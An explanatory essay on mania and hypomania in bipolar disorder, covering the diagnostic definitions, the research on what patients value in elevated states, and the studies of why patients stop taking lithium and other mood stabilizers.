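# Mania, Hypomania and the Refusal of Mood Stabilizers: Treating a Good Feeling That Patients Value

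## What are mania, hypomania and mood stabilizers, and what is the puzzle?

Bipolar disorder is a psychiatric illness that causes episodes of abnormally high mood and energy and, in most cases, episodes of depression. Mania is the severe form of the high and hypomania is the milder form; "elevated state" covers both. Between episodes, many people return to an ordinary mood, which psychiatrists call euthymia. The illness usually begins in the teens, twenties or thirties. *Bipolar Disorders*, a reference chapter for clinicians (Coryell, 2026), reports that about 2.5% of men and 2.3% of women worldwide have the illness at some point in their lives. Doctors treat it mainly with mood stabilizers, drugs such as lithium and valproate that end an episode or make the next one less likely.

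Some patients would prefer their treatment to work less well. In *When I'm manic, I feel like I put on Superman's vest*, the American psychiatrist Daniel Carlat (2025) recalls a man who did not want to stay on lithium and gave the feeling described in the title as his reason. The man did not deny that crashes followed the highs, but he was not ready to give up the highs. A second patient said that too much lithium left him "slightly underwater" and too little left him floating well above the surface. When he stopped the drug, his mind became sharp and filled with ideas, and then he became exhausted.

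Most medicine takes away something the patient would be glad to lose, such as pain, breathlessness or dread. It is also common to treat conditions that patients can't feel, such as high blood pressure. Side effects aside, a patient whose blood pressure falls loses nothing he cared about. But when the drug works for the man with the vest, it removes a good feeling that he values and would like to have again.

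Elevated states can do lasting damage and the drugs prevent a good part of it, so doctors have a serious reason to treat the danger, even if the good feeling goes with it. The puzzle remains because the man had the crashes in mind when he spoke and still wanted the highs, and no doctor can offer him a pill that removes the crashes and leaves the highs. Whether treatment is justified depends on what exactly the state is, which drug the doctor proposes and when, and who finds the state undesirable.

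### How psychiatrists draw the line between mania and hypomania

The standard definitions in the United States come from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, now in an edition called DSM-5-TR (2022). The manual builds both states from the same materials. Each needs an abnormal and persistent change of mood, together with a rise in activity or energy, and each needs at least three symptoms from a single list of seven:

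- inflated self-esteem or grandiosity
- less need for sleep (feeling rested after three hours, for example)
- more talk than usual, or a pressure to keep talking
- racing thoughts, or speech that leaps from idea to idea
- distractibility
- more goal-directed activity, or physical agitation
- heavy involvement in activities with a high potential for painful consequences, such as buying sprees, foolish investments or sexual indiscretions

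Only the last item mentions pain, and it refers to pain that may come later. A person could have several of the others and sincerely describe them as improvements. Mania and hypomania differ in how long they last and how they affect the person's life.

| | Mania | Hypomania |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Elevated, expansive or irritable | The same |
| Further symptoms | Three of the seven, or four if the mood is only irritable | The same |
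| Shortest duration | One week, or less if the person needs hospital care | Four days in a row |
| Effect on the person's life | Severe impairment, psychosis (delusions or hallucinations) or a hospital stay | None of these, but a clear change that other people can observe |

Neither definition requires happiness, because an irritable mood also qualifies. Someone who spends a week furious, sleepless and unable to concentrate can meet the criteria for mania without feeling euphoric. The manual also recognizes episodes with mixed features, in which the person has manic or hypomanic symptoms and, on most days, at least three depressive ones, such as sadness, worthlessness or thoughts of death. The puzzle about taking away a good feeling therefore applies to only some elevated states.

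The manual uses these episodes to define two main diagnoses. Bipolar I requires at least one manic episode; depression is common but not required. Bipolar II requires at least one hypomanic episode and at least one episode of major depression, and a manic episode at any time rules it out. Bipolar II has milder highs than bipolar I, but depression dominates its course, and the overall disability is similar. According to PsychDB's *Bipolar II Disorder*, an online reference for clinicians, between 5% and 15% of people with bipolar II eventually have a manic episode, which changes their diagnosis to bipolar I.

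### The clause about impairment

Most diagnoses in DSM-5-TR require that the condition cause significant distress or impairment. The Desk Reference to the Diagnostic Criteria From DSM-5-TR, in *Chapter 1. Use of the Manual* (2022), explains that many disorders have no clear biological markers and that mild symptoms often occur in people who should not be called ill, so the manual uses distress or disability to set the threshold.

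Hypomania fits this scheme badly. By definition it causes no marked impairment, and the person having it may feel no distress. If the distress-or-impairment requirement applied to the hypomania, many people with bipolar II would not meet it. The manual instead requires the distress or impairment to come from the depression or from "the unpredictability caused by frequent alternation between periods of depression and hypomania" (as reproduced by PsychDB).

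That wording appears to be unchanged in the manual's revisions. *Clinically Important changes to criteria sets in DSM-5-TR*, a list of what the 2022 edition altered, has one entry for the bipolar II criteria, about distinguishing the disorder from psychotic illnesses. The American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-5-TR Update* (2024) revised the criteria for adjustment disorders and some forms of cognitive decline, but not those for bipolar disorder.

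Suppose a woman and a man have identical hypomanias, with four or five days of confidence and quick thinking twice a year. Only the woman, who also has depressions, has bipolar II. If the man's hypomania causes him no significant distress or impairment, he does not fit the manual's residual categories either, since these require one or the other. (They might cover him if it causes some trouble, because the definition of hypomania excludes only *marked* impairment.) So a diagnosis of bipolar II does not by itself establish that the hypomania is bad for the person who has it. A doctor who wants to prevent it needs a further reason, such as its place in a cycle with depression or the chance that it will grow into mania.

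The history of the definitions gives reason to doubt that the line between an impairing state and a harmless one is solid. *Clinical research diagnostic criteria for bipolar illness (CRDC-BP)*, a proposal for stricter research definitions, traces the word "hypomania" to the 1880s, when it meant mild mania. In the 1970s the psychiatrists David Dunner and Ronald Fieve drew the line between hypomania and mania at admission to hospital. The 1994 edition of the manual moved it to severe impairment and added the four-day minimum for hypomania. There was no empirical evidence for that minimum at the time, and the proposal argues that there is still none and favors two days. *A Critical Overview of the Validity of the Current Concept* also supports a shorter minimum, citing research finding that people whose hypomanias last two or three days have as many impairments, and as much bipolar disorder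 in the family, as people whose hypomanias last longer.

The same overview also notes that "marked impairment" is a subjective judgment, and that hospital admission depends on more than the severity of the episode, including whether the person has a supportive family and whether a bed is available. Two people could have similar symptoms for a week, but only the one who lives alone might be admitted and therefore diagnosed with mania.

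The World Health Organization's classification, ICD-11, draws a similar but arguably blurrier line between mania and hypomania. In *A critique of International Classification of Diseases 11th Revision criteria* (2025), the Australian psychiatrist Gordon Parker points out that it lists identical symptoms for the two states and separates them by saying that mania causes "significant" impairment while hypomania does not cause "marked" impairment. He doubts that clinicians can distinguish the two adjectives. An earlier study by his group raises a more serious problem, since 76% of people with bipolar I and 86% of people with bipolar II reported that they functioned better in their elevated states. Parker therefore proposes that the criteria require a clear change in functioning, which may or may not be impairment.

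Those percentages come from patients' own reports, which may be too favorable, since manic patients, as Coryell notes, tend to believe they are in their best mental state. The bipolar I figure also combines hypomanic and manic states, so it does not show that three-quarters of people function better in full mania, which would contradict the definition of mania. The bipolar II figure is harder to dismiss. Even if a good share of those people overestimated how well they functioned, there would still be many whose hypomanias did them no harm that they could detect, then or afterwards. Coryell, whose chapter recommends treatment throughout, grants that hypomania is sometimes adaptive because it can bring energy, creativity and unusual social ease.

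### What the drugs are for

"Mood stabilizer" is the name of an effect. The drugs that produce it do not share one known mechanism, and they are not interchangeable.

Lithium, a simple salt, is the oldest and most widely used mood stabilizer. Doctors give it to end a manic episode, to treat bipolar depression and to prevent further episodes of both kinds. It takes four to ten days to act on mania, so a severely manic patient usually gets a faster-acting treatment as well. Patients also need regular blood tests, because the useful range of lithium levels is narrow.

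Valproate, originally an epilepsy drug, is a first choice for acute mania, usually as divalproex, and doctors also prescribe it for prevention. They use lamotrigine, another epilepsy drug, for bipolar depression and for prevention, but not to treat a mania that has already started. Antipsychotics such as quetiapine, aripiprazole and cariprazine work quickly against mania whether or not the patient is psychotic. Quetiapine and cariprazine are also among the first choices for depression in bipolar I, and many patients stay on an antipsychotic long term. Doctors commonly combine drugs. According to Coryell, all of these drugs have significant adverse effects and none works for everyone.

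These differences matter in practice to a patient who misses the highs, because a mood stabilizer can mean a sedating drug for two weeks, lithium for decades, or a drug prescribed mostly for the depressions.

### Ending an episode and preventing the next one

Clinicians divide treatment into three phases. Acute treatment controls the worst of an episode, continuation treatment brings the patient to full remission, and maintenance treatment keeps the patient there. The ethical questions differ between acute and maintenance treatment.

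In the acute phase of severe mania, the patient has barely slept, may be psychotic, and may be spending the family's savings. The drug ends a state the patient is already in. The patient is likely to object, but does so while manic and may not be in a position to judge.

Maintenance treatment is a different kind of request because the patient is well. Coryell recommends it for every patient with bipolar I once the episode has passed. By then the patient can read the leaflet, ask about her kidneys and argue. The doctor is asking her to take a drug every day, with its daily side effects, to prevent an episode at some unknown date. Some people would have their next episode in a few months, while others have only a handful in a lifetime. If no episode comes, nobody can tell whether the drug prevented one. The patient is also calm when she decides whether to give up the high, so nobody can attribute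 a refusal to elation. Carlat's patient is an example, since the question was whether he would stay on lithium.

In bipolar II, the dispute is almost entirely about maintenance treatment. People rarely see a doctor during a hypomania, because it feels fine or does not seem to them like part of an illness. They go when they are depressed. When someone proposes preventing the hypomanias, the patient is therefore usually depressed or well, and is remembering the high rather than experiencing it.

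### Four senses of "unwanted"

When people call an elevated state unwanted, they can mean at least four things, and arguments about treatment often slide from one to another.

1. *Unwanted now.* The person in the state would like it to stop. This is often false of euphoric mania and hypomania, and often true of irritable or mixed episodes.
2. *Unwanted later.* The same person, once the episode is over, wishes it had not happened, or does not want another. Debts and broken relationships are the usual grounds.
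3. *Unwanted by others.* A partner, child or colleague wants it to stop. They may bear much of the cost, and they often see the state more clearly. Coryell notes that relatives are more likely than patients to report the spending and the affairs.
4. *Unwanted by the clinician.* A professional judges that the state is a symptom or a risk and ought to be treated, whatever anyone feels about it.

In a full-blown mania with ruinous spending, the last three often disagree with the first, which makes this the easiest case for treatment. A mild hypomania in someone who gets a lot done and annoys nobody may be unwanted only by the clinician. The diagnostic criteria do not settle which of these judgments should count. Patients report their own distress, but others often have to report impairment, and the Desk Reference to the Diagnostic Criteria From DSM-5-TR tells clinicians that they will often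 need information from family members to assess it. Since either distress or impairment is enough, a state can meet this requirement even when the person in it has no complaint.

"Unwanted later" needs the most care, because a patient who is calm again may not side with the doctor. A person can regret everything that followed from a state without regretting the state itself. Carlat's patient could look back on his highs, admit what came after them, and still want them, though he presumably did not want the crashes.

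## Does an elevated state feel good, and what do patients value in it?

Carlat describes only one man. Researchers have mostly studied what other people value in their elevated states by asking them to look back and describe what was good about the experience.

Luksaite, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Positive beliefs about mania held by individuals with bipolar disorder*, gathered this work into the first systematic review of the subject. They searched five databases in March 2024, screened 819 articles and kept 13 studies, with 610 participants who had bipolar disorder. Most of the studies were small and had no common measure to average, so the reviewers coded the findings line by line and sorted them into five themes:

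- *Enjoyable feelings.* People liked the mood itself, which one of them compared to MDMA, and the way it sharpened their senses. One woman recalled that everything looked like a Van Gogh painting.
- *Vitality.* They had great energy and enthusiasm, especially for work.
- *A better relationship with oneself and others.* They felt confident, at ease in company and quick to understand people. Some found criticism easy to ignore.
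- *Ability and achievement.* Thinking felt clear and fast, and they got more done. Some believed they had reached goals that would otherwise have been impossible.
- *Creativity.* They could hold several streams of thought at once and had ideas that surprised them. For some, creative work gave the illness a purpose.

Of the things patients value in an elevated state, only the enjoyable feelings are pleasures in the narrow sense. Patients also value what they could do, how they got on with others and who they felt they were. Someone who misses being able to finish a month's work in a week would not regain that ability from a different pleasure, however intense.

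Luksaite and colleagues studied beliefs but did not test whether they were true. People can, for example, believe they are wonderful company while others find them exhausting. The reviewers warn that hypomania may help people have ideas while mania stops them from carrying the ideas out, and that existing research does not separate the two states well enough to be sure.

In *Clouds and silver linings*, one of the oldest studies in the review, Jamison, Gerner and colleagues (1980) asked 61 patients about benefits they attributed to their illness, such as greater sensitivity, sexuality, productivity, creativity and sociability. Thirty-five had bipolar disorder and 26 had unipolar depression, which has no elevated states. The bipolar patients reported strong benefits, but few of the others did. If people simply came to terms with whatever illness they had, the two groups should have answered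 more alike. Men valued the social ease of hypomania most, while women rated social ease, productivity and sexual intensity about equally. However, the questionnaire offered ready-made positive statements, which Luksaite and colleagues suspect influenced some participants' answers.

It is hard to tell from this research how common such views are. Luksaite and colleagues excluded participants who reported nothing positive, so their review cannot show what proportion of patients report something positive. Nearly two-thirds of the 610 participants came from three Australian studies by Gordon Parker's group. Several other studies recruited artists or relied on self-reported diagnoses. Few studies reported bipolar I and bipolar II separately, so a remark about "mania" may describe a mild hypomania.

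People who volunteer for an interview about the good side of bipolar disorder presumably have something good to report. But Lobban, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *Bipolar Disorder is a two-edged sword*, point out an opposite bias in long-term studies, because these often recruit through mental health services, which see the people who are doing worst. Their ten UK interviewees talked at length about what they valued. According to Luksaite and colleagues, some prized their heightened senses even when they recognized the experience as psychotic. By contrast, Russell and Moss, in *A Meta-Study of Qualitative Research Into the Experience of 'Symptoms'*, pooled interview research that was not specifically focused on benefits, and the common themes included loss of control and struggles with identity.

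### The button question

In a 2006 BBC documentary, the television personality Stephen Fry, who has bipolar disorder, asked others with the diagnosis whether they would press a button that would take it away. Lobban and colleagues report that nobody said yes, but they describe the group as a highly biased sample of celebrities and high achievers. In a 2008 Bipolar Foundation survey of 3,330 adults, 54% said they would definitely press the button.

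Parker's group and two psychologists at the University of Manchester, Siri Folstad and Warren Mansell, later studied the question. In *On being and having*, Ponticiello, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked about a magic wand instead of a button when they interviewed 20 adults in the United States whose illness was stable.

| Who answered | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,330 adults (Bipolar Foundation, 2008) | Would you press a button that removes the illness? | 54% definitely would |
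| 111 bipolar patients (Parker's group, 2012) | Does your condition have advantages? | 62% named some |
| 103 people (Folstad and Mansell) | Would you remove the disorder permanently? | About three-quarters would |
| The same 103 people | Would you press a button that lets you switch it on and off? | 48% would, on the likeliest reading |
| 20 stable adults (Ponticiello and colleagues) | Would you let a magic wand remove it today? | Split about evenly |

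In the study by Parker's group, 62% of bipolar patients named an advantage of their condition, compared with 22% of patients with unipolar depression. The 62% is not the share who would refuse the button. Only 38% of the patients approached returned the questionnaire, and those who did may have held stronger views than those who didn't.

Two sources report Folstad and Mansell's figures differently. According to Addelman (2018), in *New study sheds light on Stephen Fry's portrayal of manic depression*, they asked about a button that would remove the disorder permanently and then about one that would let people switch it on and off at will. Addelman reports that 77 people would press the permanent button and 26 would keep the disorder. Luksaite and colleagues give 75 instead of 77, a minor difference, and report that 49 people would remove the disorder "only if the effect was reversible". The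 75 and the 49 cannot be separate groups, because together they exceed the 103 participants. Most likely everyone answered both questions, and 49 people said yes to the switch.

If so, the result is odd, because the switch seems to offer everything the permanent button does: a person could turn the disorder off and leave it off. Yet at least 26 people must have chosen permanent removal and rejected the switch. Perhaps they did not trust themselves with it, or perhaps they understood the question differently. Either way, they do not seem to have wanted their highs available on demand.

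Every version of the button is a flawed test of whether people want the highs, because it takes away the depressions too. Someone who loves his hypomanias might press it because he cannot face another depression, and someone else might refuse for reasons other than the highs. The advantages patients named to Parker's group were empathy, self-awareness, creativity, productivity and self-confidence, and a person could plausibly learn the first two from being depressed. In the Manchester survey, people who saw the disorder as part of their identity were less likely to want it gone. Mansell thought that the people who would keep the disorder would take high moods without it if they could.

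Ponticiello and colleagues looked more directly at the highs themselves. All their participants had steady work or study and stable housing, and had been out of hospital for at least six months. Three-quarters had bipolar II, and two also co-wrote the study. The researchers sorted the benefits that participants described into lasting or "true" ones, such as insight, resilience, empathy and creativity, and temporary or "false" ones, such as outgoingness, productivity and drive. The temporary benefits are much of what people enjoy about a high while it lasts. One woman knew that some people leave their mania untreated because they like the feeling, but described her own as "a good drug, but it has a really bad comedown".

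### Why the mood rises and stays up

Good moods usually fade. Psychologists have proposed several explanations of why they might persist or grow in bipolar disorder.

In *A Review and Synthesis of Positive Emotion and Reward Disturbance*, Gruber (2011) proposes that people with bipolar disorder, or at high risk of it, have positive emotions that are stronger, last longer and depend less on their surroundings than other people's. She calls this "positive emotion persistence". In two experiments, people in these groups reported more positive emotion than comparison groups while watching positive, neutral and negative films. In another, experimenters put people in a good mood and then measured their happiness four times. Patients in remission stayed happier than healthy participants throughout. People with the disorder also tend to dwell on good feelings, which may prolong them.

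The positive emotions seem to be mainly joy and pride. People at risk of bipolar disorder reported more of both during the films, but no more compassion. This does not fit well with some patients' reports that a high brings them closer to others, although feeling at ease in company is different from feeling compassion.

Much of Gruber's evidence comes from people who were well or students at risk, so it shows a tendency rather than how mania feels. She deliberately left out irritable mania. Not all the findings agree, since middle-aged patients in remission reported less joy than people without a psychiatric illness. Gruber suggests that years of disruption or sedating drugs might explain this.

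According to the reward hypersensitivity model, people with bipolar disorder react too strongly to goals and rewards (Koenders, Dodd and Karl, 2020). A promising project produces a surge of energy and activity and reduces their need for sleep, and the surge can become hypomania or mania. *Psychological processes in bipolar affective disorder* (2009) found that people who responded more to reward had more manic symptoms, though a correlation cannot show which causes which.

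Gruber distinguishes wanting, the excitement of anticipating a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. Many researchers think that both are unusually strong in bipolar disorder. But the two can differ in strength, and someone in an elevated state might pursue ten projects very eagerly and enjoy them only moderately. Looking back, that person could mistake the eagerness for pleasure.

Mansell and colleagues' integrative cognitive model, which Luksaite and colleagues find the most helpful on this subject, gives a central role to how people interpret their own moods. It describes a loop:

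1. A person's mood and energy begin to rise.
2. The person reads the change as a sign of something wonderful, with a thought such as "I can achieve anything when I'm high".
3. The person acts on the thought by working through the night or seeking out more company. The model calls these "ascent behaviours".
4. The activity raises mood and energy further, and the person feels that the thought was right.

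Someone who reads the same early signs as a warning might go home and rest, which would lower the activation. So if the model is right, a patient's high opinion of elevated states helps intensify them, which makes it difficult for someone who welcomes a mild high to keep it mild.

### How often the high is irritable or mixed

Almost everyone with bipolar disorder seems to have felt some elation. In *Low self-recognition and awareness of past hypomanic and manic episodes*, researchers identified 40 people in the general population with a bipolar diagnosis and asked about their most severe elevated episode. All but one recalled elevated mood. But an episode can contain both elation and a good deal of misery, and estimates of how often this happens vary enormously with the definition used.

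The DSM-5 definition of mixed features is the strictest and gives the lowest figures. Under it, *The State of the Art of the DSM-5 "with Mixed Features" Specifier* reports mixed features during elevated episodes in about 20% of people with bipolar I and 5% of people with bipolar II (mixed hypomania only). *Clinical research diagnostic criteria for bipolar illness (CRDC-BP)* reports on 2,179 patients who entered drug trials with acute mania, of whom 644 (30%) met the different definition of a mixed episode in an older edition of the manual. Depressive symptoms also occurred among the patients whose mania was classed as "pure".

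Symptom scales give a much higher figure. *The influence of depressive and manic symptoms on suicidal ideation* covers 903 outpatients and 14,213 clinic visits, with manic and depressive symptoms rated separately at each visit. Patients were hypomanic or manic at 1,025 visits, and at 585 of those (57%) they also scored above the cutoff for depressive symptoms.

*Mixed Features in Bipolar Disorder* (Cafaro, Macellaro and colleagues, 2023) helps explain the gap. The manual does not count irritability, anxiety, distractibility or agitation toward mixed features, because these can occur in both depressive and elevated episodes. That makes sense for telling diagnoses apart, but it makes the manual's figures a poor guide to pleasure, because anxiety and agitation are unpleasant whatever the diagnosis. The scale totals may overstate how unpleasant elevated states are, since a depression scale can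 count short sleep that a manic person does not mind. The share of elevated states with a substantial unpleasant side is therefore probably well above 5% or 20%, but 57% may be too high.

A larger analysis, *Mania and bipolar depression*, suggests that unpleasant elevated states are not rare. It compared average depression scores from 17,937 visits by 806 patients. Patients scored higher when they were hypomanic or manic than when they were not, even though the visits without elevation would have included ordinary depressions. Women in elevated states tended to have more depressive symptoms than men.

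Irritability is common too. *Irritability in the Mix*, a 2026 paper, cites research in which up to 72% of patients with mania had dysphoria (irritability, hostility and aggression). It also cites a study that followed patients and found them irritable about half the time, whatever mood state they were in. So some of the irritability in an elevated state might have been there anyway, and it does not show that the high made the person feel worse.

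None of these figures measures the proportion of elevated time that people enjoy. A rating that covers several days can combine pleasant days with miserable ones, and the patient may remember mainly the pleasant ones.

### Being high and being happy

Some patients enjoy being high but do not regard it as happiness. Russell and Moss (2012), in *High and happy?*, interviewed four people with a bipolar diagnosis about the difference. The participants welcomed the excitement of being high, and one recalled a burst of energy that made her want to dance all the time. But they associated happiness with peacefulness, self-acceptance and connection with other people, and being high with chaos and damaged relationships. They found the line hard to draw, and Russell and Moss call one theme "conceptual fuzziness". Four people cannot show what patients in general think, but their accounts show that someone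 can sincerely report great enjoyment and, without contradiction, deny having been happy.

In *Phenomenology of implicit anxiety in euphoric mania*, the philosopher Yosuke Taniuchi argues that some euphoric people are anxious without feeling it. He takes happiness to be peace of mind, which means having no anxiety or having come to terms with it. He relies heavily on the psychiatrist Alfred Kraus's description of a patient known as Z. Z felt supremely confident when manic, but he also reported needing other people to confirm how good and just he was, and struggling desperately to persuade them.

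Taniuchi infers from this that a person who keeps needing proof of his own worth must be suppressing a doubt about it. The possibility of rejection shapes what Z notices and does, even while he feels wonderful. Taniuchi thinks the frantic activity of some manias serves to keep such a doubt out of awareness. He concedes that ordinary happy people may suppress anxieties too, but says they can do so without keeping up a pace the body can't sustain.

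An obvious objection is that anxiety nobody feels does not make a feeling less pleasant. Taniuchi replies that this takes too narrow a view of anxiety. He draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that anxiety about our existence governs how we live even though it is nearly always hidden from us. Taniuchi argues that to discover the anxiety in mania, a person must reflect on his motives afterwards and come to understand the good feeling differently, because simply paying attention will not reveal it.

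This reply may show that something like anxiety was driving Z. It does not answer the objection about pleasure, because a motive that Z discovers a month later cannot have spoiled the feeling at the time. The reply counts against the mania only if a good state requires more than feeling good, and Taniuchi says that his view of happiness is the opposite of hedonism.

His evidence is also thin. He admits that Z may have been consciously anxious, in which case Z's mania was not purely euphoric. His other main example is Theodore Roosevelt, whose exuberant campaign for conservation he attributes to an underlying sensitivity to anxiety. But Roosevelt may simply have cared about conservation. If both doubt and wholehearted enthusiasm count as signs of hidden anxiety, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. Taniuchi does not claim that every mania works this way, and he acknowledges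 that nobody yet has a valid method of detecting hidden anxiety.

His idea could still matter to a patient who looks back and recognizes desperation in his own high, because he may come to see treatment as relief when he had seen it only as a loss. Patients who don't recognize any desperation have no reason to believe it was there just because a theorist says so.

### Enjoying it, remembering it fondly and wanting it back

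Surveys of what patients value tend not to distinguish between enjoying the state at the time, remembering it fondly, and wanting it again after thinking it over, although a person can do any of these without the others.

To measure how much people enjoy an episode as it happens, researchers would have to ask them during it. The clinic ratings were taken during episodes but cover only symptoms, and most of what people reported about enjoyment in the interviews and questionnaires came from memory.

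A person's current mood can affect how they remember an elevated state. In one study by Parker's group, 82% of 219 patients reported being creative in their elevated states, and most of the patients were depressed when they took part. Luksaite and colleagues note that people often present their highs as a counterweight to the suffering of depression. Depressed patients may therefore remember a high as better than it felt. They could also remember it as worse, because depression can darken all memories.

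A person can remember mania fondly and still, on reflection, not want it back. The woman who called her mania a good drug remembers the pleasure well but does not think it was worth the consequences. Other people do want it back. Luksaite and colleagues mention a group of ten people who had come to learn how to prevent relapses, yet only one of them wanted to stop having mania. This is a clinician's recollection of a single group. Someone may also want another episode for reasons other than pleasure, as a writer might if she had finished a novel during a tense, sleepless hypomania.

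The button questions come closest to measuring this wish, but they are about a whole illness. It would be better to ask people, while they are well, whether they would choose another episode like one they have actually had, with all its consequences. Someone could easily want to repeat a productive week in spring but not a mania that ended in hospital.

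## How often do patients stop their drugs because they miss the highs?

Researchers have found patients who stop their drugs because they miss the highs, but they appear to be a minority of those who stop, probably a small one, and nobody has counted them well. Wanting another high does not necessarily lead a patient to give up lithium, though clinicians often assume it does, and some patients agree with them. Parker (2023), in *Impact of mood stabilizers on creativity*, quotes a patient called Martin, who said that people miss the "euphoric quick problem-solving" of a milder mania and that this is one of the biggest reasons they go off their medication.

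### Where the belief comes from

The belief owes a good deal to Kay Redfield Jamison, a professor of psychiatry at Johns Hopkins who has bipolar disorder herself. In 1979 she and two colleagues, Gerner and Goodwin, published a survey of what patients and physicians thought about lithium. Manwani, Szilagyi and colleagues (2007), in *Adherence to Pharmacotherapy in Bipolar Disorder Patients*, describe it as the first systematic study of whether bipolar patients take their medication. Some patients who had not kept to their lithium did report missing their highs, according to Kleindienst and Greil (2004), in *Are Illness Concepts a Powerful Predictor of Adherence to Prophylactic Treatment*. It was not the usual answer, though. By Manwani and colleagues' account, the most common reasons were feeling depressed, being bothered that a drug controlled one's moods, and being bothered by having a long-term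 illness. (Feeling depressed looks like the opposite of missing a high, but the two may overlap, since a depressed patient has more reason than most to want a high back.)

Jamison's own history has probably done more than the survey to spread the belief. She described resisting lithium in her memoir, *An Unquiet Mind* (1995). In a talk to psychiatrists, covered in AJMC's *Human Nature Limits Good Medication Adherence in Bipolar Patients, Jamison Says*, she called the high "as addictive as it gets" and said people will do anything to recapture it. She also said the patients most likely to respond to lithium, those with euphoric and grandiose manias, are the least likely to take it.

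In the same talk, however, she said that by far the biggest problem is that patients stop once they feel better, because they see no point in going on. Patients can stop for this reason without missing the highs. A 26-year-old woman with bipolar I, interviewed for *Medication non-adherence in re-admitted patients at a psychiatry hospital* (2025), had thought that you take the pills, feel better and can then stop taking them. The first manic patient to do well on lithium, whose case the psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949, seems to have been similar. Kleindienst and Greil quote Cade's description of a man who went happily back to his old job, grew careless about his medicine and finally stopped taking it.

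Many people also fail to take drugs that don't take away any pleasure. Jamison compared her patients with people exposed to anthrax in 2001, of whom only 61% to 64% took their antibiotic as prescribed. She also cited a review of 25 studies, which found that 40% to 45% of people with bipolar disorder do not take their medication as prescribed. A short course of antibiotics is very different from decades of lithium. Still, more than a third of the people exposed to anthrax didn't take their pills properly, so the somewhat higher rate in bipolar disorder can be explained without assuming that patients miss their highs.

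### What patients answer, and what clinicians expect them to answer

Pope and Scott (2003), in *Do clinicians understand why individuals stop taking lithium?*, tested the clinicians' belief. They used laboratory records to find 72 people who were taking lithium and gave them a questionnaire about reasons for stopping. They gave the same questionnaire to 41 clinicians who treated those people. The clinicians picked "missing highs" and feeling well with no need for medication as the most likely reasons. The patients most often chose being bothered that medication controlled their moods, being bothered by the idea of a chronic illness, and feeling depressed. These were also the top three reasons in 1979.

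This is good evidence that clinicians overrate missing the highs as a reason for stopping, but it is weaker than it first looks. Thirty-nine of the 72 patients were taking their lithium as prescribed, so they were explaining why they might stop rather than why they had stopped. The other 33 had lapsed in the past and ranked the reasons similarly. Pope and Scott call the agreement among patients high, but they report a coefficient of 0.059, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The agreement is therefore weak, though unlikely to be due to chance. Patients seem to have had many different reasons, with a few ranked somewhat higher than the rest.

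The sample also leaves out some of the people who matter most, because anyone who had quit lithium for good in order to be high again would not have had the recent blood test needed for inclusion. Scott and Pope (2002), in *Nonadherence With Mood Stabilizers*, give more detail on what appear to be the same 72 people, as part of a group of 98. Before sending invitations, the researchers dropped 36 candidates, some because they were in hospital or too unwell. Of the 146 people invited, 41 did not reply, declined or did not turn up. Twenty of the 98 had major depression without any elevated states, so some of the lithium patients may have had no highs to miss.

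In an earlier study, the Manwani group interviewed people with both bipolar disorder and a substance use disorder. None of them said they skipped a drug because they were concerned about it controlling their moods, even though this is supposed to be one of patients' leading reasons and the group appears to have adapted its interview from Jamison's own instrument.

Manwani and colleagues suspected that substance use explained the conflict, so they compared 58 bipolar patients who had a substance use disorder with 57 who did not. Of the 141 reasons patients gave for not taking their medication, 32 were attitudes toward the illness and 29 were side effects. Patients with a substance use disorder often said that they had been drunk, high or hungover, or had not wanted to mix drugs. Patients without one complained more about the number of pills or a confusing prescription.

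The comparison could not settle the question that prompted it, because the researchers had no separate category for mood control. They might have counted a remark about it under attitudes toward the illness, along with remarks such as "I thought I was cured". They had no category for missed highs either, so they could have counted those under attitudes, under the 21 "mood-related" reasons (which covered depressive and manic symptoms) or under the few miscellaneous ones.

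The way researchers ask probably matters at least as much as whom they ask. Manwani and colleagues trained their interviewers not to prompt or suggest answers, whereas Pope and Scott's patients responded to ready-made items. A patient may agree that it bothers him to have his moods controlled by a pill, yet never think to mention it unprompted. The same could be true of missing the highs, so an interview without prompts may undercount it and a checklist may overcount it. Concern about control did appear, however, in a 1996 study of manic patients that Manwani and colleagues summarize. In that study, 64% did not fully keep to their medication, and the most common reasons were denial of illness and a lack of control over their lives.

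Kleindienst and Greil measured patients' attitudes first and then tracked who stayed in treatment, rather than relying on explanations given after the fact. In a German trial, 171 bipolar patients received either lithium or carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug also used as a mood stabilizer, for two and a half years. Patients filled in a questionnaire about their illness and treatment at the start, while they were well. Among those on lithium, patients who trusted the drug and their doctor and expected fewer bad effects stayed in the trial longer. Attitudes did not predict who dropped out on carbamazepine.

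The number and severity of side effects that doctors recorded did not predict dropping out on either drug. Scott and Pope found something similar in Britain, where patients who missed much of their medication were more likely to deny that their illness was severe but had about the same side-effect scores as the rest. Neither team measured separately whether patients missed their highs, but the results suggest that a patient's stated reason for stopping may not be the whole explanation. In the German trial, patients with worse attitudes at the start later felt more impaired by side effects, although they did not have more of them. So a patient who never wanted lithium may sincerely say that he stopped because of the tremor.

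### What doctors wrote down

Medical records can cover far more people than interviews can, and they include people who quit their medication. *Reasons for lithium discontinuation in men and women with bipolar disorder* (Öhlund, Ott and colleagues, 2018) examined the records of 873 people in northern Sweden who had taken lithium for bipolar disorder or schizoaffective disorder, a related illness with more prominent psychosis. Between 1997 and 2013, 54% stopped at least once, intending to stop for good. The records gave a reason for 561 of these episodes, and more than one reason for over a third of those.

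Adverse effects played a part in 62% of the episodes. Diarrhea was the most common (13%), followed by tremor (11%). In 21% of episodes, lithium did not work, or the patient or doctor thought it did not. Feeling well accounted for only 4.6%, and men gave this reason three times as often as women. Emotional blunting accounted for 5.5%.

The researchers did not list missing the highs as a reason, but they pooled psychiatric reasons that came up in fewer than five episodes each. If doctors recorded missed highs and the researchers counted them as a separate reason, that reason appeared in fewer than 1% of episodes. More likely, any such cases ended up under another heading, since a patient who wanted his highs back might simply have refused the drug, said that he felt well, disputed the diagnosis or complained that lithium had blunted his emotions.

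| Recorded reason | All episodes (561) | Patient's decision (334) | Bipolar I or schizoaffective (253) | Bipolar II or other (308) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused medication | 34 | 34 | 23 | 11 |
| Felt well | 26 | 26 | 12 | 14 |
| Disagreed with the diagnosis | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Emotional blunting | 31 | 29 | 9 | 22 |
| Total | 97 | 95 | 49 | 48 |
| Share of episodes | 17% | 28% | 19% | 16% |

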